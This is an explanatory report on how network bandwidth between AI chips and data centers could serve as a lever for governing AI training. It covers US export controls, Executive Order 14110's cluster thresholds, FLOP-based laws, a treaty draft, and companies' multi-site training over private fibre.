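# Network links as a lever for governing AI training

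## How AI training uses networks, and where a rule could act

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange data throughout training. That data travels over cables inside server racks, between racks in a building and, increasingly, between buildings hundreds of kilometres apart. Because training depends on these links, controlling them might give governments another way, besides controlling chips, to track or limit the most powerful AI systems.

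The idea belongs to compute governance, the attempt to track, limit or steer AI development through the computing hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the basic case for hardware as a point of control. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can deny someone chips much more easily than data, algorithms or a finished model. Regulators can also measure computing power, usually in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point), and the total FLOP of a training run gives its size. A small number of companies dominate chip design and manufacture. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) extends the argument to companies that rent out computing power, which could keep records, verify what their customers do and act against those who break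 the rules.

A count of chips doesn't show how they are connected, however. Ten thousand chips in one building, joined by fast links, can train a single large model together. The same number spread across hundreds of places with ordinary internet connections can serve finished models to customers, but will struggle to train a large one by standard methods. The difficulty depends on what the chips have to send each other.

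### What the chips exchange

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which determine the text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers over many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model, which predicts each next token. The chips measure the error, then work backward through the model to compute the gradient, which has one value for every parameter, indicating how to change it to reduce the error. They then apply the changes. Dante's entire *Divine Comedy* comes to about 125,000 tokens, less than 4 percent of one batch for OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026).

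One chip cannot train a large model. By the same source's rough estimate, a single chip would need more than three years to train a model of about a billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and today's large models have hundreds of times as many parameters. Memory is an even tighter limit. A hundred billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 GB, and training often takes four to ten times that much. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips, usually in several ways at once, and each way produces its own network traffic.

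In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Because the copies have seen different text, they arrive at different gradients, and they have to combine these before anyone changes a parameter. This exchange is gradient synchronization. It happens once per step, and its size follows from the size of the model:

gradient size = number of parameters × bytes per value

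If every copy sent its gradient to every other copy, the traffic would grow steeply with the number of copies. The common method passes pieces of the gradient around a ring instead, so that each of *n* copies sends 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* times the gradient size. Each copy sends the equivalent of one gradient when there are two copies and just under two when there are a hundred, and the amount stays below two however many copies are added.

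Two other methods split the model itself. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within each layer among chips, which must combine partial results several times per layer. For a small model of 128 million parameters on eight chips, Avesani and colleagues calculate that tensor parallelism requires an exchange of 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds while text passes forward through the model. Data parallelism for the same model requires one exchange of 256 MB per step.

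Because of this difference, engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack, where links are fastest, and assign data parallelism to the slowest links. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes this arrangement in the largest clusters of that year. A rule about long-distance links will therefore mostly affect gradient synchronization.

Pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data, follows the pattern above, but some other work on AI chips does not. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, copies of the model attempt tasks, an automatic process scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the parameters to favor whatever scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, which means running a model to obtain outputs, as chips also do when customers use a finished product. Copies that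 answer different requests do not need to synchronize. Reinforcement learning combines a great deal of inference with a smaller amount of conventional training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that generating the attempts takes more chip time than computing the updates.

### From the server to the seabed

A link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, measured in bits (Mbps, Gbps, Tbps and Pbps, each a thousand times the one before) or in bytes (MB/s, GB/s, TB/s). One byte is eight bits. A link's latency is the time a signal takes to travel from one end to the other.

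The fastest links run inside a server or rack and belong to whoever owns the servers. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, lists the NVLink connections of its Rubin generation at 3.6 TB/s per chip, counting both directions, which is twice the speed of the preceding Blackwell generation. Seventy-two Rubin chips in one rack share 260 TB/s.

Connections are slower between racks than within them. Microsoft connects the Blackwell chips in its Fairwater data centers across the building at 800 Gbps (100 GB/s), according to its *Infinite scale* (2025), about a ninth of what the same chip can send over NVLink. The data center operator owns this network too. Microsoft builds its network on Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks, partly so that it can use commodity equipment.

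The next layer is data-center interconnect, the fibre and optical equipment that join separate data centers. The largest companies build their own or lease fibre from carriers. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between a pair of regions. Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a single year. The American carrier Lumen has advertised large fibre deals with Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *The State of the Network* (2026), an annual survey by the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography.

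The public internet, a set of connected networks run by many operators, is far slower for any single user. The median upload speed on fixed lines in the United States was 68 Mbps in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Ookla*, an IEEE ComSoc post on the speed-test company's data. A business line might offer 10 Gbps.

Submarine cables carry more than 99 percent of the data that moves between continents. TeleGeography counts 596 systems now in service, and large modern ones carry hundreds of Tbps each. One of them, MAREA, runs between the United States and Spain and belongs to Microsoft, Meta and the Spanish carrier Telxius, as RCR Wireless' *Twenty-thousand leagues under the sea* reports. Telephone companies used to own most cables jointly. Now Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are major investors, and a handful of such companies use 74 percent of international capacity. Yet international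 bandwidth is small by the standards of AI data centers. The total in use worldwide was a little over 6.4 Pbps in 2024, less than half the low end of Meta's range for one pair of regions.

A company that trains frontier models often owns or leases every link its training traffic crosses, so a regulator can see that traffic only if the company cooperates or is legally compelled to give access. Governments have more control over telecommunications carriers and over undersea cables, which need permits to come ashore.

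### One model, two kinds of traffic

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, worked through the numbers for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, its gradient takes up 671 billion × 2 bytes, or about 1.34 TB. They assume a step of 10 seconds, which they offer only as a reasonable order of magnitude. The bandwidth that each copy of the model needs is then

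(parameters × bytes per value) ÷ seconds per step = 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 134 GB/s ≈ 1 Tbps

in each direction. Their own total is about twice as high because it adds sending and receiving together.

Serving the same model requires only that requests come in and answers go out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per chip, a generous figure for existing hardware, and two bytes per token. For a unit of 72 chips,

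10,000 tokens/s × 72 chips × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

or about 12 Mbps. Training needs nearly 100,000 times as much. An error of ten times in either estimate would still leave a gap of several thousand. The two researchers also measured the difference on a pair of servers with two GPUs each. Training kept about 1 GB/s flowing between the servers, while inference averaged about 10 kB/s. That is again a factor of roughly 100,000, although four GPUs and small models say little about how a commercial service behaves.

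Training sends far more data than inference between 72-chip units, but the gap closes inside them. A large model answering a request may run on many chips that constantly exchange data. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, a single exchange during inference can move a few megabytes, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). A rule that slowed the links inside a rack would therefore harm inference as well as training. Loading a model onto a unit is another exception, since the parameters amount to the same 1.34 TB as a gradient, though they travel only once and in one direction.

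The table shows how long one such gradient takes to cross each layer if it has the link to itself.

| Link | Bandwidth, one way | Time to send 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one Rubin chip | 1.8 TB/s | 0.75 seconds |
| Network inside a building, one chip | 800 Gbps | 13 seconds |
| Data-center interconnect, low end of Meta's range | 16 Pbps | about a millisecond |
| Business internet line | 10 Gbps | 18 minutes |
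| Median US home upload | 68 Mbps | 44 hours |
| MAREA submarine cable, whole system | 200 Tbps | 0.05 seconds |

Chips in a building send in parallel, so a unit of 72 would need about 0.2 seconds rather than 13. Private fibre is much faster than the public internet, so a training run that would stall on home connections can span several sites of one large company. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining a model of this size over 60 Mbps home lines, with four-byte values and no special methods, would take about 5,000 years.

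The distance between sites adds little to training time. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal covers 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds, or about 0.24% of a 10-second step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites along a 4,800 km network. Over 6 Pbps links, sending the gradient would take roughly 190 milliseconds and distance would add 24 milliseconds, so both fit within a step of about 5 seconds. Latency is negligible here because the updates are large and are sent only once per step.

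Tensor parallelism, by contrast, is limited by latency. If chips exchange data every 1.5 milliseconds, a signal can travel only 300 km between exchanges, so chips at distant sites would spend most of their time waiting. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes this method as confined to fast, short links such as NVLink. For training between distant sites, the quantity worth regulating is bandwidth, but the amount needed varies. Low-communication training needs far less because distant copies of the model work alone for many steps before exchanging compressed updates.

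Reinforcement learning also weakens the comparison. The machines that generate attempts send back very little data, but they need the latest parameters. Even for a model of 8 billion parameters, that means sending about 16 GB to each of those machines per step (*AuroraRL*, 2026). For the 671-billion-parameter model, it would be 1.34 TB. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this traffic by sending only the changed values and their positions, in compressed form. This works because reinforcement learning changes the parameters so slightly that, after rounding to two bytes, typically fewer than 1 percent of the values differ from the previous version. The method cut traffic by a factor of about 60 to 100 across models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with no loss of accuracy.

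At that rate, 1.34 TB shrinks to between 13 and 22 GB, which a 10 Gbps line carries in under 20 seconds. The chips that compute the updates still need fast links among themselves, but the inference machines, which do much of the work, can be almost anywhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their comparison applies mainly to pretraining that updates all of a model's parameters, but developers now use a good deal of computing power for other kinds of training.

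### Four uses of a network in a rule

A law can set a network speed above which chips or clusters need a licence or must be reported. The speed is a proxy for what the hardware could do, so nobody has to inspect traffic. It is hard to choose a speed that will still separate training from other uses once engineers have adapted to the rule.

A rule can also impose an interconnect limit, a physical cap on the bandwidth between groups of chips that permits inference but makes large-scale training impractical. Such a cap is conceivable because of the 100,000-fold gap between the bandwidth needs of training and inference. Anything that narrows this gap, such as low-communication training or reinforcement learning, weakens the case for a cap.

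Network traffic can also provide evidence about training. It comes in regular bursts because chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports this pattern for a model with 145 billion parameters, and finds that the model's design and the way engineers divide it among chips are enough to predict which chips will exchange data. An inspector could check an operator's declarations against the volume and timing of the traffic, or use a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the data for later checking. The inspector would first need access to the links, which the operator usually owns.

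Finally, a government can cut off network access across its border, by refusing a cable permission to land or by barring foreign customers from chips in its territory. These rules have to restrict who may connect at all, because limiting bandwidth would do little. A developer who rents chips in another country needs only a low-bandwidth connection to send instructions, since the gradients stay inside the foreign data center. The finished 671-billion-parameter model can then be sent over a 10 Gbps line in 18 minutes.

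## Network speed as a legal threshold in United States rules

The United States has written network speed into its AI rules twice. An October 2022 export control set a threshold for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and an October 2023 executive order set one for the speed of the links between machines in a data center. The Commerce Department dropped the chip threshold after a year, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

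### The October 2022 control on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote its rule to keep China from obtaining advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip covered by entry 3A090, new to the control list, and the Bureau would refuse applications by default. The entry covered only chips that reached both of two thresholds.

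One threshold measured arithmetic. The Bureau multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and drew the line at 4,800. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication puts long and short numbers on one scale:

300 trillion operations/s × 16 bits = 4,800

600 trillion operations/s × 8 bits = 4,800

The other threshold was a communication speed, an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 GB/s or more. This rate included both sending and receiving, over every connection except those to the chip's working memory. A chip also met the threshold if its owner could program it to reach 600 GB/s, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by putting a software lock on a fast chip.

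For Nvidia's data-center chips, most of that rate comes from NVLink. The test therefore applied to the shortest links in a data center, which tensor parallelism depends on, and did not cover the network between servers, buildings or countries. It also exempted gaming cards, some of which do as much arithmetic as a data-center chip but lack fast links to one another.

Nvidia's two main data-center chips of the time reached both thresholds. The older A100 only just did, with 4,992 on the arithmetic scale and exactly 600 GB/s, while the H100 had 15,824 and 900 GB/s. Because the control covered only chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s, and in 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with NVLink cut to the same speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues,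 2025) attributes the H800's reduction to regulatory compliance. The H800 needed no licence, though it kept the H100's full speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses, more than three times the threshold.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it later built R1. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in unusual detail how engineers worked with the H800's slower links.

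V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. In most layers, the chips must send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so much of this traffic had to travel between servers. The engineers put the ratio of computing time to communicating time at about 1:1, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time not computing.

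DeepSeek's main remedy was DualPipe, a schedule that pairs work on the model's predictions with work on the gradient and sends the data for one while computing the other. DeepSeek says this makes the traffic between experts and between pipeline stages fully overlap with computation. The engineers also sent outgoing tokens as 8-bit numbers, which halves that part of the traffic compared with 16 bits. And they saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, the method that slow NVLink hurts most.

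They also planned the route of each token around the two speeds available. Each server had eight network cards of 400 Gbps each, running InfiniBand, a fast data-center network. Zhao and colleagues describe these cards as compensation for the weaker NVLink. A chip could send 50 GB/s to other servers and about 160 GB/s to the chips beside it. (The official 400 GB/s counts both directions, so 160 GB/s looks like a working figure for one.) DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once for each server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips inside. Because NVLink is 3.2 times faster, it can make 3.2 deliveries for every arrival:

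4 servers × 3.2 experts per server ≈ 13 experts

V3 sends each token to only eight such experts, so even the reduced NVLink had spare capacity. The network between servers was the tighter constraint, and the 2022 test did not restrict it.

DeepSeek wrote some of its communication code in low-level instructions and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for moving data. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens still finished in less than two months. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024.

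DeepSeek did not repeat the training run on H100s, so its report cannot show how much time the slower links added. It also designed the model to suit its hardware, and a less skilled team might have lost far more time. Still, a control meant to keep Chinese companies from training strong models has to work against the most skilled of them.

Slower links between chips also slow inference. Zhao and colleagues calculated a ceiling on how fast a model like V3 could produce text for one user if each chip held a single expert. Over 400 Gbps network cards, exchanges between chips take about 242 microseconds per layer, which limits a 61-layer model to about 67 tokens per second. Over NVLink at 900 GB/s in one direction, as in a rack of 72 newer chips, the ceiling rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical, but they suggest that a threshold on chip-to-chip speed is a poor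 way to single out training.

### What replaced the transfer-rate test

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rule in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published its report on V3. It had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the Bureau was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter, citing public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter.

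The rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) is inconsistent about the transfer-rate test. The Bureau says in reply to one public comment that it is keeping the test, but the new text of entry 3A090 contains none. The only remaining transfer-rate threshold, 150 GB/s, is in a lower category that mainly affects exports to countries such as Iran, North Korea and Syria.

The new entry uses two quantities. Total processing performance is the old arithmetic measure with a clearer definition, and performance density divides it by the area of the chip:

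total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Exporters need a licence for a chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. They also need one for a chip with a performance of 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. For a band of weaker data-center chips, an exporter can instead notify the Bureau, which decides within 25 days whether a sale to China may go ahead without a licence.

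The density measure is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together do the same work. In 2022 the Bureau had treated slow links as an obstacle to combining chips. By 2023 it assumed that buyers would combine them anyway, and it limited computing performance instead of transfer rate. The new limits also covered powerful gaming cards that the transfer-rate test had let through, so the Bureau wrote an exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, with prior notice required for the most powerful of them.

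Nvidia adapted again with the H20, its next chip for China. It had a total processing performance of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's, but its NVLink speed was back at 900 GB/s. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Link speed was again a criterion, but the government applied it through an instruction to one company and published no threshold.

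In January 2026 the Bureau began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, matters a great deal for inference. The published thresholds concern arithmetic, density and memory.

### Executive Order 14110 and large clusters

A threshold for single chips does not account for how many chips a buyer connects. The export rules address this with a separate definition of a "supercomputer", and exporters need a licence for many items bound for one in China. The definition covers systems that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision operations per second, or 200 quadrillion in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. When a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered,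 the Bureau replied in 2023 that a supercomputer typically has thousands of processor cores in one location on a fast network. It added that computers working together over the internet across long distances do not meet the definition.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, applied a similar idea to companies in the United States. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the most powerful AI models and on large computing clusters, including where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Until the department wrote its own definitions, a cluster was reportable if it met three conditions together:

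- it had "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- the machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them through other machines. The order did not specify whether the 100 Gbps applied to each cable or to each machine's total bandwidth. It also did not specify the numerical precision of the operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about twice as many 8-bit ones, so 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit. At full speed, either cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold for a trained model, in under twelve days.

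As in the 2022 chip control, a cluster that failed any one condition fell outside the definition. Suppose a company placed 40,000 H100s in each of two cities. Neither site would reach 10²⁰ operations per second, even in 8-bit arithmetic, so the company would not have to report either. Ordinary connections between the sites would fail the speed condition, and even private fibre as fast as the network inside a building would not bring the pair under the definition, because the machines would not be in a single data center.

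The order's separate threshold for models, 10²⁶ FLOP in total, had no network condition, so a company that used both sites for one training run above that size would still have had to report the model. But the government would have learned from a cluster report where large training could happen before anyone trained there, while the model threshold depended on the developer's own account of a particular run.

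In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It kept the capacity threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, raised the one for network speed from 100 to 300 Gbps and dropped the requirement that the machines share a single data center. Dropping that requirement would have brought in some clusters that span several sites, although the words "data center networking" left it open to dispute whether fibre between cities counted. The higher speed would have excluded some clusters that the order covered, because servers of the A100 generation commonly used 200 Gbps network cards.

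Neither threshold marks a natural boundary for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each copy of DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1 Tbps in each direction if a training step lasts 10 seconds. If nine servers of eight chips hold one copy, each server needs about 120 Gbps, slightly above the order's threshold and well below the proposed one. A developer who trained for a minute between exchanges would need only about 20 Gbps per server, but would make fewer updates to the model. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could have chosen a network just below the threshold and adjusted its training to suit.

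President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Commerce Department had not yet made its proposal final.

### Rules that count operations

Two laws now in force avoid the problem of networks by counting only total training FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

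A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP crosses both thresholds whether it takes place on one campus or at twenty sites with slow links, so a developer cannot legally avoid them by moving chips apart or installing slower cables. Compliance with such a law is hard to check, however. An inspector can count chips and read the speed printed on a network card, but has no comparable way to measure the operations a model consumed months earlier, and that figure comes from the developer's records. Whether a developer could hide a run by splitting it among many small sites is a separate dispute that depends on how well such training works.

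### A treaty draft that combines the tests

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of threshold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival, and proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and would require approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. Governments would also have to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

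The treaty defines a covered cluster as any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have a combined bandwidth between servers of more than 25 Gbps, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore count even if no cable joins them, as do two sites 1,000 km apart joined by a fast enough link. Executive Order 14110 required both co-location and fast links, so a company could avoid coverage by giving up either.

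Scher and colleagues explain the numbers as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual can afford, and 25 Gbps is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the treaty by accident. At the same time, 16 H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and, by the same arithmetic, about two years to reach 10²⁴.

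The memory limit is meant to obstruct training across many small sites. In the usual form of low-communication training, each site holds a full copy of the model, and training needs several times the memory of the parameters alone. 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, which would be enough for a model of about 65 to 160 billion parameters but not one the size of DeepSeek-V3.

The V3 run makes a convenient test of all these definitions. Scher and colleagues put it at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

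| Rule | Threshold | DeepSeek-V3 and its 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|
| US chip control, 2022 | 4,800 on the arithmetic scale and 600 GB/s | No licence: 15,824 but only 400 GB/s |
| US chip control, 2023 | 4,800, whatever the links | Licence needed |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second at one site, over 100 Gbps | Too small: at most about 4% of the capacity |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Below, at about a third |
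| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Below, at about 3% |
| Treaty draft, clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Covered, 128 times over |
| Treaty draft, training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The thresholds are so far apart because the order, the European law and the Californian law single out the largest developers for reporting and safety duties, whereas the treaty is meant to stop further progress.

The network speed threshold in the treaty draft mainly helps inspectors, who do not have to prove what an owner uses a link for if it connects two groups of chips at more than 25 Gbps. Below that speed, separate sites count as one cluster only if they work together, which inspectors cannot tell from the hardware. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters or rotate chips among sites to escape monitoring. Enforcing this requires finding very small installations. Scher and colleagues think intelligence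 services could probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the size at which the treaty begins to apply. To find anything smaller, they would rely on each government to search its own territory, using compulsory declarations, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers, while international inspectors observe.

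## Frontier companies' private fibre between data centers

Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data center, but the largest developers now build clusters that span several. They connect the sites with fibre that they own or lease, separate from the public internet. These networks are fast enough for ordinary pretraining across sites, so a rule that relied on distance to prevent it would not stop the companies with the most chips.

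Companies link data centers mainly because it is hard to get enough power at one site. In 2025 Epoch AI cited projections that training clusters would reach 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. John Ketchum, who runs the country's largest utility, NextEra, said that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". A request to connect 200 MW or more to the grid took over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build expensive lines for one customer that might go bankrupt, so they may prefer several smaller customers in different regions.

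Heat is a related limit, because each rack of 72 chips in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers draws about 140 kW, nearly all of which the operator has to remove as heat. By November 2026, power and cooling limits were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centers, according to Shilov (2026).

According to Koley and Singh (2026) in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, Google builds near energy sources and spreads AI work among campuses over its network because data is much easier to move than electricity. Tomás (2026) reports in *Nokia says AI pushes optical networks into the scale-across era* that Nokia also links scarce power to demand for new fibre, though Nokia sells optical equipment and so has an interest in the trend.

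### How the links work

Engineers call the connections inside a rack scale-up networking and those between racks at the same site scale-out networking. Scale-across networking extends the training network to other buildings or distant data centers, so all the chips can work as one system. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) uses the term for the company's Spectrum-XGS Ethernet product line.

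A company can lay its own cable or lease dark fibre, strands that a carrier has put in the ground without the equipment to send light through them. The customer installs transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each strand carries many wavelengths at once. With 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbps, a standard arrangement, one pair of strands (one for each direction) carries

64 × 800 Gbps = 51.2 Tbps

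Distance makes it harder to avoid losing data. When a switch's memory is almost full, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and the data already in the fibre has arrived. Over 100 km this round trip takes about a millisecond, and one 800 Gbps port receives 100 MB in that time. Meta therefore uses switches with unusually large memories on its long links.

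Engineers also reduce what has to cross the fibre. NVIDIA's training software keeps tensor parallelism inside each site and synchronizes gradients between two sites in three steps:

1. The chips at each site add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanges its slice with its counterpart at the other site.
3. The chips at each site share the finished slices among themselves.

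Each site sends only one gradient over the fibre per step, however many copies of the model it holds. For a model of 340 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 680 GB per step in each direction. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the link must carry about 0.54 Tbps, less than one 800 Gbps wavelength. The software cuts the exchange into chunks and sends them while the chips compute, which keeps much of the delay from slowing training.

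### What companies have tested and built

NVIDIA measured how much distance slows training using Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split cluster reached more than 96 percent of the single site's speed. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time it would take over 1,000 km of straight fibre. The sites combined their gradients at every step, as a single cluster would, so distance slowed training but did not change the kind of update they made. The test used a small cluster by current standards.

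China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, reports similar results. It trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 120 km of fibre at more than 95 percent of single-site performance, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom achieves 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. Developing Telecoms also reports a later pilot in which the carrier trained a 177-billion-parameter model over 500 km and reached 97 to 99 percent. The 500 km path looped between Beijing and neighbouring Tianjin, so the signal travelled much farther than the distance between the sites.

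A more ambitious Chinese claim is supported by less evidence. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* reports that the Future Network Test Facility joins 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre, and that its director, Liu Yunjie, says it is 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes the same network as a test infrastructure for future network designs. Its best-known demonstration moved 72 TB of radio telescope data about 1,000 km, according to Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km*. Copying a file over that distance is far easier than synchronizing chips every few seconds.

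Google has been training models across sites the longest. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the company trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, "across multiple sites", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini*. Google's sites were close together. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) described three sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, and expected the four to form a 1 GW cluster by 2026.

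Google now offers much larger combinations. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) write in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that its network supports up to 134,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in one data center and more than a million across several sites as one training cluster. For Nvidia chips, the maximum is 960,000 across sites. They describe no training run of that size. Inside one data center, the 134,000 TPUs share a network with 47 Pbps of bandwidth between its two halves (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*). Traffic between sites uses Jupiter, a separate network that also connects the chips to storage. Google doesn't give the bandwidth of the links between sites.

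Microsoft has linked sites that are farther apart. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) from each other, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the choice of locations to the availability of land and power. In it, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that training the largest models takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, but the Wisconsin site officially opened only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Microsoft has published no efficiency figure for training across the two sites.

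Microsoft built this network partly with new fibre and partly by repurposing fibre it acquired years ago. The industry usually counts every strand separately, so 120,000 miles of fibre may have required far fewer miles of digging. By that count, a single 288-strand cable about 420 miles long would contain all of it.

Meta is building Prometheus, a 1 GW cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs, in several buildings within one region. The network inside each building can typically carry about 4.5 times as much traffic as the links out of it. Meta can accept this because well-planned training keeps most traffic local. The company also plans to spread AI clusters over regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. By October 2026 it had built regional backbones for longer distances, according to Sunkad and Baldonado's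 *OCP Summit 2026* (2026). Meta's capacity between a pair of regions ranges up to 48 Pbps, roughly what Google provides between two halves of a cluster inside one data center.

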